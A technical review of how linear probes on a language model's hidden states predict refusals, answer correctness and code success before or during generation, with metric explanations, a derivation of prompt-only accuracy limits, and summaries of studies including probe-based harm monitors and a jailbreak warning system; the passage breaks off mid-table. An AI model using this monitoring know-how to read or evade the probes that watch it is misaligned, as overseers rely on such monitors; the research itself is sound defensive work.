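# How well probes predict a language model's behavior before and during generation

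## Where a probe reads and what it is asked to predict

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As it writes, it computes internal vectors called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on these hidden states without changing the model. They use probes to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request or answer correctly.

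A pre-generation probe reads only the states that the model computed from the prompt. A response-token probe reads states at tokens the model has already generated. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) point out in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* that a warning before generation lets an operator withhold the answer, fetch supporting documents or route the question to another model without first generating the text. A response-token probe has more information to use, but how much more has to be measured, and the result depends on details such as which token the probe reads and how answers were judged correct.

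### One request, from prompt to answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) gives a small logic question that makes a good running example. The engine does not start, and it is not raining. If the engine starts, it is raining. If the valve is not closed, it is raining. Is the statement "the valve is closed" true, false or unknown?

Before a chat model receives the user's text, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of control tokens that mark where each speaker's message begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so many templates end with a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The last prompt token is therefore usually part of the template and identical for every request.

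Reasoning models complicate this a little because they write out their thinking before they answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose template puts the marker that opens the thinking block in the prompt, so the first generated token is already part of the thinking.

Once generation starts, a probe can read at any point in the response. One response that Kirin sampled from Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, begins with a restatement of the facts and rules. Next come the inference that the valve must be closed because it is not raining, the conclusion that the statement is true, and finally an answer line with the letter A.

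| Where the probe reads | What the state there can depend on | Type of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last instruction token | The whole request, without the closing template tokens | Pre-generation |
| Last prompt token | The complete prompt | Pre-generation |
| First generated token | The prompt and one token of the response | Response-token |
| Partway through the reasoning | The prompt and the response so far | Response-token |
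| Just before the final-answer line | All of the reasoning, which may already state the answer | Response-token |
| Last token of the response | Everything | Response-token |

Other tasks have their own token positions to probe. For generated code, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares four positions, all in the response: the first token of the response, the first token of code, the last token of code, and the last token overall.

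### Why so many probes read the last prompt token

All of these models are transformers. A transformer passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates that token's vector. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Including the input embedding, a probe can read from 29 vectors at each position.

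Attention in these models is causal, so a token's state can draw only on that token and earlier ones. A state halfway through the valve question therefore contains nothing from the second half. As Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, a representation of the whole request exists only from the last instruction token onward. The closing template tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between two requests' states at those tokens must have come through attention.

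The last prompt token also has a special job. Call its position $T$ and its final-layer state $h_L(T)$. The model draws its first output token from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L(T))\big),$$

where norm rescales the vector, $W$ turns it into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model then feeds the chosen token back in as input, the state at that new position produces the second output token, and so on. Kazei reads at $T$ for this reason among others: the state there summarizes the whole prompt, it sits one linear step from the first output token, and the model has not yet committed to any words that could contaminate the reading.

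Experiments support reading from the end of the prompt. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on individual prompt tokens to predict which option Llama-3.1-8B would pick in a multiple-choice question. On one dataset, CosmoQA, predictions from tokens in the first quarter of the question were near random, and the score jumped at the final tokens.

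Because $T$ is one step from the output, a probe there can easily read anything that shows in the first word of the response. A model about to begin with "Sorry" has nearly committed to refusing, and a probe that predicts the refusal may be doing little more than predicting the next token. The first word of a long proof, however, reveals much less about how the proof will end.

Papers that report early readings can differ by one token in where the probe reads. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports that a probe can predict refusal "before any visible thinking", but by the paper's notation the main probe reads the state of the first token in the thinking trace, at index 0. The model has already sampled that token, so the reading comes one step into generation. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), index 0, or "position zero", is the state after the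 model has processed the prompt and before it has produced any output. The difference probably matters little in the first paper's setting. A classifier given only the first thinking token's identity stayed close to chance, with pooled AUROCs (the ranking score explained below) between 0.50 and 0.60, and separate probes along the prompt showed the signal rising sharply toward its end. It can matter more for a model that answers directly, without thinking, because the first token can be the entire answer.

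### Training a probe and scoring it

To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on many prompts, save the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and label what the model went on to do. They then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes close to the labels, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Kazei's recipe is fairly typical. It standardizes the states, compresses 2,048 dimensions to the 16 directions along which they vary most (784 questions cannot pin down 2,048 weights), and fits a logistic regression. It trains on four fifths of the questions, tests on the remaining fifth, and rotates until every question has served as a test case.

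How examples are divided between training and test data matters a great deal. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model overstated its results because rows built from a single source item ended up in both sets. Splitting by question fixes this. It also helps to compare a probe with a much simpler predictor. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe at the last prompt token predicted whether a model's code would pass with an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, a fair part of the probe's improvement over chance. Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the information is present in the state, not that the model uses it.

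Some probes read the model's state at one token position, while others combine the states at many. Mean pooling averages the states over a span of tokens. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead use attention pooling, which gives token $j$ a weight proportional to $\exp(q \cdot h_j)$, where $h_j$ is the state at that token and $q$ is a learned vector. This lets informative positions count for more. On prompts, attention pooling beat a linear probe on mean-pooled states by up to 23.1 AUROC points (on a 100-point scale).

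With averaging, a high probe score at the end of a response may reflect something much earlier. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) follows a running average through responses that contain a corrupted operand (a wrong value in a calculation). Once that value enters the average, it stays there, and the probe's score remains above the alarm threshold for the rest of the response. Averages over a prompt also behave differently from averages over a response. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), averaging prompt tokens failed to reproduce the structure that appears when averaging generated tokens. The paper attributes this to the prompt being a fixed outside context, while generated tokens keep becoming context for the tokens after them. Comparing an averaged prompt with a single response token therefore changes both where the tokens come from and whether they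 are averaged.

Three scores recur in this literature, and scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* documents all of them.

AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two answered requests score 0.1 and 0.4 and two refused ones score 0.35 and 0.8, the refused request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

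Balanced accuracy requires a threshold. It averages the share of positives and the share of negatives that the probe classifies correctly. If a model answers 90 requests and refuses 10, a probe that always predicts "answered" has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for outcomes of 0, 1, 1 and 0 give a score of 0.055. Halving all four forecasts keeps their order, so the AUROC stays at 1, but the Brier score worsens to 0.176. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that outcomes forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time.

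### Refusal, correctness, harmfulness

A probe's score can be no more meaningful than the labels behind it, and labeling is messier than the tidy metrics suggest.

**Refusal** means that the model declines to do what the prompt asks. The simplest way to label refusals is string matching. Mishra and colleagues count a refusal when the first 256 tokens of the reply contain a phrase from a fixed list. This misses replies that hedge, sanitize the request or decline in other words, which can distort the evaluation of a probe. One of their probes seemed to detect harm better than the model's own refusals did, but much of that advantage came from replies the string matcher had wrongly counted as answers. Ri and colleagues instead require three of four safety classifiers to agree. Kazei has a language model label each answer as correct, a refusal or wrong, and a second model with web search gave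 the same label for 87% of the items. Results from these last two studies may not carry over to each other, because Ri and colleagues study requests that are harmful or merely sound harmful, while Kazei studies refusals where the model lacks a fact, typically about events after its training data ends.

**Correctness** means that the answer matches a reference or passes a check. Kirin uses a truth-table checker for logic questions and compares final numbers for grade-school math. Even with these checks, the label can be wrong. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of the model's math answers counted as correct; with 448, 94.2% of its parseable answers did. Many of the "errors" under the shorter limit were answers cut off before they were finished, so a probe trained on those labels would partly predict length.

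Most pre-generation work labels one answer per question, usually the one the model produces by picking the most likely token at each step. Miftakhova and Zaytsev object that this answer can be right while most of the answers the model would sample are wrong. They draw ten samples per question and train the probe to predict the share that are wrong. One minus that share is the success probability for correctness. A prompt-only probe can't recover more than this, because its input is the same for every sample from a given prompt.

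**Harmfulness** can refer to the request or to the response. When a model refuses a harmful request, only the request is harmful. Mishra and colleagues take their harm labels from the datasets that supplied the prompts, so their labels describe requests. Labeling a response requires judging the text the model wrote.

### Forecasting an answer and checking one

In the valve example, a probe that reads just before the final-answer line comes after the sentence in which the model concludes that the valve must be closed. The probe can therefore score well by checking that conclusion, without forecasting. Kirin originally placed a probe there and described the reading as "strictly pre-answer", but later found that 871 of 1,557 parseable answers (56%) to a set of new logic questions stated the correct conclusion before that point. The revised test reads only the first 48 generated tokens, and only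 in responses that have not yet committed to an answer. A probe that predicts correctness from such an opening, called an answer-free prefix, is much more plausibly forecasting.

Even this distinction is unclear, because an explanation can reveal the answer before stating it. Ashok and May describe a question about whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit or resorb bone. The model's explanation begins by saying that osteoclasts break down bone tissue. It hasn't named an option yet, but a reader can already tell which one the model will choose. A detector that looks for answers in set formats may well classify this opening as answer-free.

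A probe that reads before generation and targets the model's behavior has to predict that behavior, because there is no answer yet to check. A probe for whether the request is harmful can also read before generation, but it classifies text that already exists rather than predicting anything.

Researchers interpret the early scores in three ways. Ashok and May's results suggest that the prompt state already predicts most of the outcome, often well enough to skip generation. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's results suggest that the written response adds substantial information, since the advantage of probing after generation was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Kazei's baselines suggest that early accuracy mostly reflects the prompt, at least for correctness on Qwen3-1.7B, where the hidden state added about three percentage points or less over simple features of the question.

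## How accurate a prompt-only prediction could ever be

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in half of its sampled responses. A probe that reads only the prompt can't predict which ones will be correct, because the sampling hasn't happened yet. Its best forecast is 0.5 for every response, so its score will look mediocre however well it reads the hidden state. It therefore helps to compare an early probe's score with the highest score any prompt-only predictor could reach.

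### Deriving the limit

*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) proves the general result for a forecaster who gains information. The derivation below, which applies that result to prompts and prefixes, is this report's own.

Let $Y$ be 1 if a response shows the outcome, such as a correct answer or a refusal, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_0$ be the probability that $Y=1$ given the prompt, and $p_t$ the probability given the prompt and the first $t$ sampled tokens. When the outcome is a correct answer, $p_0$ is the success probability from the previous section.

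Take any forecast $f$ that depends only on the prefix at $t$. Once the prefix is fixed, the expected squared error is

$$p_t(1-f)^2 + (1-p_t)f^2 = p_t(1-p_t) + (f-p_t)^2.$$

The last term vanishes when $f=p_t$, and nothing the forecaster does can change the other one. The best possible Brier score at $t$ is therefore

$$B_t = \mathbb{E}[p_t(1-p_t)],$$

where the average runs over prompts and prefixes. Setting $t=0$ gives the limit for a pre-generation probe.

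For a single prompt, the average of $p_t$ over all the ways the first $t$ tokens could come out is $p_0$. The improvement from reading those tokens is then

$$B_0 - B_t = \mathbb{E}[p_t^2] - \mathbb{E}[p_0^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p_t-p_0)^2].$$

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the tokens never change the probability. Because the changes are squared, small ones have little effect. Tokens that change the probability from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 lower the Brier score for that prompt by 0.01, while a change to 0.2 or 0.8 lowers it by 0.09.

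At the end of the response, a fixed grading rule makes $p_t$ either 0 or 1, so the best Brier score is 0. Seeing the whole response can therefore eliminate the ideal prompt-only forecast's error, $\mathbb{E}[p_0(1-p_0)]$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this quantity prediction variance. Adding it to the variance of $p_0$ across questions gives the total variance of a model's correctness.

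These results depend little on the choice of the Brier score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a matching identity for every proper loss, meaning every loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probability is the true one. AUROC has no formula as simple, but Tasche notes that the conditional probability is also an optimal ranking score, so a prompt-only probe would get its highest possible AUROC by outputting $p_0$.

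### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and the calculations are this text's own. Three types of prompt are equally common, and the model succeeds on them with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The ideal prompt-only predictor outputs exactly those numbers, and its Brier score is

$$\frac{0.09+0.25+0.09}{3} \approx 0.143.$$

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn successful response has a higher score than a randomly drawn failed one, with ties counted as half. Successes come from the three types in the ratio 1:5:9 and failures in the ratio 9:5:1, which gives 225 equally likely pairings. The success has the higher score in 171 of them and ties in 43, so the AUROC is 192.5/225, or 0.856. This is the highest AUROC a prompt-only probe could reach on this mixture.

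Now suppose the first few tokens split the middle type evenly, so that half of its responses have a success probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, while the other two types stay the same. The best Brier score falls to 0.113. The drop of 0.03 is the 0.09 from above averaged over the three types. The AUROC rises to 0.889.

By contrast, on a test set split equally between prompts with success probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98, the ideal prompt-only predictor has an AUROC of 0.98 and a Brier score of 0.0196. Seeing the complete response could therefore lower the Brier score by at most 0.0196. A probe with an AUROC of 0.856 on this set would be missing much of the information available from the prompt. Depending on how success probabilities are spread across the test questions, the same AUROC can be the best possible from the prompt or well below it.

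Real test sets also have such a limit, which repeated sampling can estimate. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, scores each response by the share of *other* responses to the same problem that were correct. On 192,315 responses from DeepSeek-R1, this gives an AUROC of 0.873. But 92% of the problems had only one other response, which gives a very rough estimate of $p_0$. In the three-type example, replacing $p_0$ with the result of one other response cuts the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.713, so the limit on the DeepSeek data is probably well above 0.873.

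Two smaller collections give much better estimates because they have 256 responses per question. Bulut gets 0.917 for Llama-3.3-70B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 0.981 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. On the MATH problems, reading the response could hardly improve the ranking.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

A pre-generation probe gives every response to a prompt the same score, so every within-question comparison is a tie. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, even for an ideal predictor.

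Pooling responses to many prompts hides this. Bulut writes the pooled score as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of success–failure pairs in which both responses answer the same question. Many probe studies collect one response per question. Then $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled score can't show whether a probe has learned anything about the individual response.

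*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which pooled and within-question AUROC differ. One question has nine correct responses out of ten, and all ten get a score of 1. Another has one correct response out of ten, and all ten get a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5.

Pooling can also make a real gain from generation look small. In the worked example, when the early tokens split the middle type, the pooled AUROC rises by only 0.033, although it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 among responses to a single middle-type prompt.

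The rule assumes that one model wrote all the responses. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) compares coding agents built on different models as they work on the same software issue. Within an issue, a score based only on the issue's difficulty necessarily gets 0.5, but one based only on which model produced each run gets 0.72. A later section covers whether real probes beat 0.5 when the model is held fixed.

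### Greedy decoding and other policies

$p_0$ depends on how the model picks its tokens as well as on the prompt. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ picks a token with probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the token's original probability, so lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the limit as $\tau$ goes to zero. *Surprise Masking* (2026) shows that in this limit, the probability of a given text goes to 1 if each of its tokens is the single most likely one at its step, and to 0 if any token is less likely than another option at its step. The output remains random only where tokens tie exactly for most likely.

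Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the output, assuming the software and hardware add no randomness. Each $p_0$ is therefore 0 or 1, so the best possible Brier score is 0 and the best possible AUROC is 1. Since the response leaves no uncertainty to reduce, a response-token probe that still beats a pre-generation probe on greedy outputs does so only because the text makes the outcome easier to detect.

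Any shortfall from a perfect score under greedy decoding therefore comes from limits on what the probe can extract. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.79 for linear probes on greedy math answers from two Qwen2.5-Math models. In principle, a predictor with unlimited computation could score 1 in both cases by running the model, but a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the entries in one vector. That vector may also lack some of the information needed, because later tokens depend on the states of all the prompt tokens, not just the last.

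The table applies four decoding policies to the three invented prompt types. Majority voting here means that at least three of five samples must be correct.

| Policy | Success probability by type | Best prompt-only Brier score | Best prompt-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.143 | 0.856 |
| Majority of five samples | 0.009, 0.5, 0.991 | 0.089 | 0.937 |
| At least one of five correct | 0.410, 0.969, almost 1 | 0.091 | 0.899 |
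| Greedy | 0 or 1 for each prompt | 0 | 1 |

Changing the decoding policy can change which outcome a probe should predict, as well as the limit on its accuracy. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models. As the temperature rose, the probability of success usually either fell from 1, or rose from 0 to a peak and then fell. In a common variant of the second pattern, the peak comes just above zero temperature. This happens mostly on easy questions that the model gets wrong under greedy decoding but often gets right with a little randomness. A probe trained on greedy labels would learn to predict failure on these questions, and would then be wrong about most of the sampled responses.

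Lugoloobi and colleagues account for this dependence by defining success rate for a given question and decoding policy, and they train separate probes for separate policies. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's average AUROC was 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for a majority vote of five. They suggest that deterministic generation makes the target less noisy. That fits the theory, but the averages are weak evidence for it because they give the 30 questions of AIME 2025 (a math competition) the same total weight as the 5,000 test questions from MATH. The model solved only two of the 30 greedily. On MATH alone, the AUROC was 0.837 for greedy answers and 0.838 for voting. For the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average was lower for greedy answers (0.68) than for voting (0.85), and that model solved none of the AIME questions greedily and one by voting.

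The evidence that the labels changed is stronger. Voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH from 72.4% to 76.3%, so at least 3.9% of the questions changed label.

Probes that predict the success rate itself are also limited because researchers must estimate that rate from a finite number of samples. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 samples per question for the smaller Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. When the true rate is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 with 50 samples and 0.22 with 5. Even a probe that predicted every $p_0$ exactly would disagree with the GPT-OSS labels fairly often, which makes scores for the two groups of models hard to compare.

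### Why a later probe can do worse

The derivation guarantees that the best possible forecast from a longer prefix is at least as good as the best from a shorter one, but an actual probe at a later token can still do worse than one at an earlier token. Although the prefix at token 32 includes the whole prompt, the hidden state at that token is a single vector and may not preserve everything an earlier vector held.

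Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's identity splits a probe's expected loss into miscalibration, the information lost in compressing the input to a score, and the uncertainty that would remain with the full input. If the input is the prefix, more tokens can only shrink the last term, but the other two can grow by more than it shrinks. Recalibrating the probe removes only the miscalibration. In their example, two equally common groups have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the forecast is always 0.5. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 worse than the best achievable because it ignores the difference between the groups.

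A linear probe can miss information that the state contains. If success depends on whether two features match, for instance, a weighted sum of them may not predict it. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested for this by training a small two-layer neural network on the same prompt states. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, the network's average AUROC was 0.76, against 0.64 for the linear probe. This is weak evidence that the linear probe missed information, because the entire advantage again comes from AIME 2025, where the model failed only two questions. On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the linear probe did better.

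Bulut's results show more convincingly how much accuracy a probe can lose when it reads states later in the response. Bulut used the 128 MATH problems on which the other responses' pass rate predicted outcomes with an AUROC of 0.981, and ran the saved responses through a compressed copy of the model to recover its hidden states. After four generated tokens, a linear probe on the latest states had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. By token 16 it had dropped to 0.586, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and from token 32 it stayed near 0.55. The sample contained the same responses up to token 128, so short answers dropping out can't explain the fall. The prompt was also still in the model's context, so the prefix contained at least as much information as before. Bulut's explanation is that the latest states at first retain some information about the problem's difficulty, which fades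 as the model generates more of its response.

A probe that reads the last prompt token and a later token together avoids part of this problem, since its weights on the later token can be set to zero. With limited training data, it may still do worse than a probe that reads only one token, because it has twice as many weights to fit.

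## The case that the prompt state already predicts the outcome

A linear classifier applied to the prompt state, a single vector, can often predict which answer a model will reach after a paragraph of explanation, or whether a program it hasn't started writing will pass its tests. Researchers who build such probes argue that an operator can therefore often skip generation, or at least choose in advance which model should generate the response.

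### Answering without the explanation

Ashok and May take this idea furthest. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to explain its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) and trained a probe to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong. Each multiple-choice prompt ended with "Explanation:", and the probe read the state at that colon in layer 18 of 32.

The paper measures consistency, which is how often the probe matched the model's eventual answer. It depended heavily on the dataset, reaching 88% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, but was poor on MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. Ashok and May cut every multiple-choice question to two options, so guessing would match the model's answer about half the time.

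They therefore let the system abstain. The probe gives each option a probability, and $m$ is the highest of these for a given question. On a held-out validation set, they look for the lowest threshold $q$ at which

$$\frac{\text{number of questions with } m \ge q \text{ where the probe matches the model}}{\text{number of questions with } m \ge q} \ge 0.9.$$

When $m$ reaches $q$ on a new question, the system returns the probe's prediction as the answer and the model generates nothing. Otherwise, the model writes its explanation and answers as usual. If no threshold reaches 90%, the model answers every question this way. On the multiple-choice datasets, $m$ reached $q$ on 37% of questions on average.

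Ashok and May describe the error rate as provably bounded, which seems too strong. The conformal prediction theorem they cite applies to accuracy over all inputs, counting abstentions as errors. A system that abstains on most inputs can't be 90% accurate in that sense. The 90% is better read as a target, and accuracy fell short of it on one of the tasks below.

The full experiment covers 27 datasets. Some contain multiple-choice questions, and the others involve judging sentiment, topic, toxicity or whether evidence supports a claim. The system saved an average of 65% of the model's forward passes, each of which generates one token, and at least 4.7% on every dataset. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.46 percentage points, and the largest drop was 1.34 points.

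Accuracy rose because the probe's predictions tended to differ from the model's answers on questions the model got wrong, and when there are only two options, a prediction that differs from a wrong answer is right. The accuracy figures therefore show that the shortcut did little harm, but not that the probe reproduced the model's choices.

The choice of tasks also favors early prediction. Ordinary text classifiers can judge whether a film review is positive from the review alone, without generating any text. A probe can match the model on such a task by doing the same. The saving is still real, but the answer depended little on the explanation.

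The probes also worked on datasets they had not seen. For multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Ashok and May trained the probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. The system then saved 81% of the passes and lost 2.3 points of accuracy on average. Both figures were higher than on familiar datasets, which suggests that the probe cleared its threshold too easily on unfamiliar data. Among Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, consistency was higher for the larger models.

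### Warnings about refusals and broken formats

The same method can predict other behavior. For that behavior, how often the probe makes a prediction matters as much as its accuracy.

Ashok and May tested refusals on two question sets, KnownUnknown and SelfAware, which include questions that have no answer. The model reasoned about each question before answering or declining. The probe cleared its threshold on just over 15% of KnownUnknown and 44% of SelfAware. On WildJailbreak, which mixes harmless requests with malicious ones, the figure was 83%. Consistency was above 90% on all three. The WildJailbreak prompt told the model to refuse malicious requests, so the probe could reach high coverage there by recognizing malice in the request. A later section covers refusal under ordinary conditions.

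In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Ashok and May add that a warning system built on the probes reduces jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse) by 91%. The usefulness of such a system also depends on how many harmless requests it stops.

Format failures were harder to predict. One task required exactly three numbered points, and the other required a JSON object (a structured data format) with specified fields. On the JSON task, the probe made predictions for at least 8% of cases on two datasets and for none on a third. Its consistency fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target. When the probe was used to predict whether the model would be confident in its answer, it typically cleared the threshold on about 4% of cases, so its predictions may be right, but it gives no warning for the other 96%.

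The method failed when Ashok and May applied it to an important task, predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be incorrect. The probes' results were near random. The researchers suggest that a probe can't detect an error when the model lacks the information needed to recognize it.

### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) had much more success with open-ended questions in *No Answer Needed*. They avoided multiple choice because lucky guesses make the labels less reliable. Their six models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each gave one answer per question at temperature zero.

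Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They average the last-prompt-token states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, giving $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and do the same for the questions it got wrong, giving $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference between the two averages is the correctness direction, $w$. A new state $h$ gets the score

$$\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},$$

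where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. The score measures how far the state lies toward the "correct" side.

They learned the direction from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the same TriviaQA questions. Its inputs were text embeddings, vectors that a separate OpenAI model computed from the question alone, and included none of the answering model's states.

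| Test dataset | Example of what it asks | AUROC of the correctness direction, six models | AUROC of the text-embedding baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Notable People | A person's year of birth | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Cities | The country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Math operations | "What is 5 plus 2?" | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
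| Medals | The country that won an Olympic event | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues base their argument on the middle rows, where the text-embedding baseline loses much of its accuracy on new subjects while the correctness direction mostly keeps working. If the direction had only picked up quirks of trivia questions, it shouldn't be able to predict which birth years a model will get right. Only 160 training examples were needed for robust results, and 2,560 were enough to match the full training set of 48,540.

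The TriviaQA row is less favorable. The baseline beat the direction for five of the six models, and a stronger baseline using boosted decision trees beat the direction for all six, with AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.898. So a predictor that never saw the model's hidden states did better on questions like those it was trained on. The direction's advantage on new subjects is better evidence that the states contain information the baseline lacks, although there are exceptions. On Medals, the baseline was ahead for Qwen 2.5 7B. On the math operations, asking Llama 3.3 70B how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.835 for the direction.

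Two features of the setup make the early prediction easier. Most answers are very short, often just a country or a year, so the last prompt token is only a few steps from the end of the answer. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, which counted as incorrect, and those questions clustered at the far negative end of the direction. Part of the AUROC may therefore come from predicting that the model will decline to answer, which is often apparent from its first words.

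Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the failure on GSM8K arises because factual and arithmetic correctness correspond to different directions. But the trivia direction did well on simple arithmetic, so the difficulty seems to lie with word problems that take several steps. Another possible explanation is that the prompt's examples gave only a final number, which discouraged the models from writing out their work. The models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems.

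More importantly, the direction learned from trivia failed to transfer to GSM8K. A direction learned from GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of test cases correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes directly on GSM8K and got AUROCs of 0.762 and 0.778 for greedy answers from two Qwen2.5-Math models. Their probes also transferred from one kind of math to another. For majority-vote answers from the 7B model, a probe trained on the MATH benchmark had an AUROC of 0.720 on GSM8K, close to the 0.767 of a probe trained on GSM8K. So the prompt states do help predict success on word problems, but a probe trained on trivia doesn't capture the relevant information.

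### Code, with prompt length removed

Predicting whether a program will work is a harder test than predicting a birth year, because a program can be hundreds of tokens long. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks programs against unit tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 passed 40.1% of the tasks on its first attempt. A probe on the model's hidden states before generation predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

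To find out how much the probe relied on length, the study removed length from the hidden states. For each of the 2,560 dimensions, it fitted a straight line predicting the value $h_j$ from the number of prompt tokens $n$, using only the training tasks, and subtracted the prediction:

$$h_j' = h_j - (a_j + b_j n).$$

A probe trained on what remained after subtracting the linear effect of length still reached 0.842, only 0.039 lower than before. This subtraction could leave a nonlinear relationship with length intact, but three nonlinear models given only the length did no better than the linear one. The reported 95% intervals, about ±0.01, come from 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks, so they understate the uncertainty about new tasks.

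A side result also supports the early-prediction view. When its first attempt failed, the model saw its failed code and the error message and could try up to four more times. Only 20 of the 266 failed tasks ever passed. Failure therefore seems fairly stable for a given model and task, which is the kind of property a prompt state could predict. However, every attempt was limited to 1,024 new tokens. A task whose solution doesn't fit would fail every time, and the probe could predict that failure just by predicting the solution's length.

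Prompt length is also a fairly weak baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench, but required only one of five samples to pass for a problem to count as solved. Their probes scored 0.91 and 0.90 for two Qwen2.5-Coder models. Length scored 0.64 and 0.61, but a classifier using only weighted counts of the prompt's words scored 0.86 and 0.84. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word-count classifier scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81. A probe that still predicts the outcome after controlling for length can therefore be picking up other features of the prompt, including task difficulty, which a later section examines.

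### When the model writes or reasons more

If the response itself helps determine the outcome, predictions from the prompt should get worse as responses get longer. Ashok and May found that longer outputs were harder to predict, but the correlation between output length and consistency was only −0.061, so length explained less than half a percent of the variance. Most of their outputs were short explanations, though, so this is weak evidence about long reasoning.

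Lugoloobi and colleagues provide a better test with GPT-OSS-20B, a model with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. They trained a separate probe for each setting to predict whether a majority vote of five answers would be correct. The average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. The table gives the AUROC for each dataset, with the model's accuracy in brackets. AMC is a set of problems from a high-school math competition.

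| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 (86.6%) | 0.842 (91.4%) | 0.855 (92.0%) |
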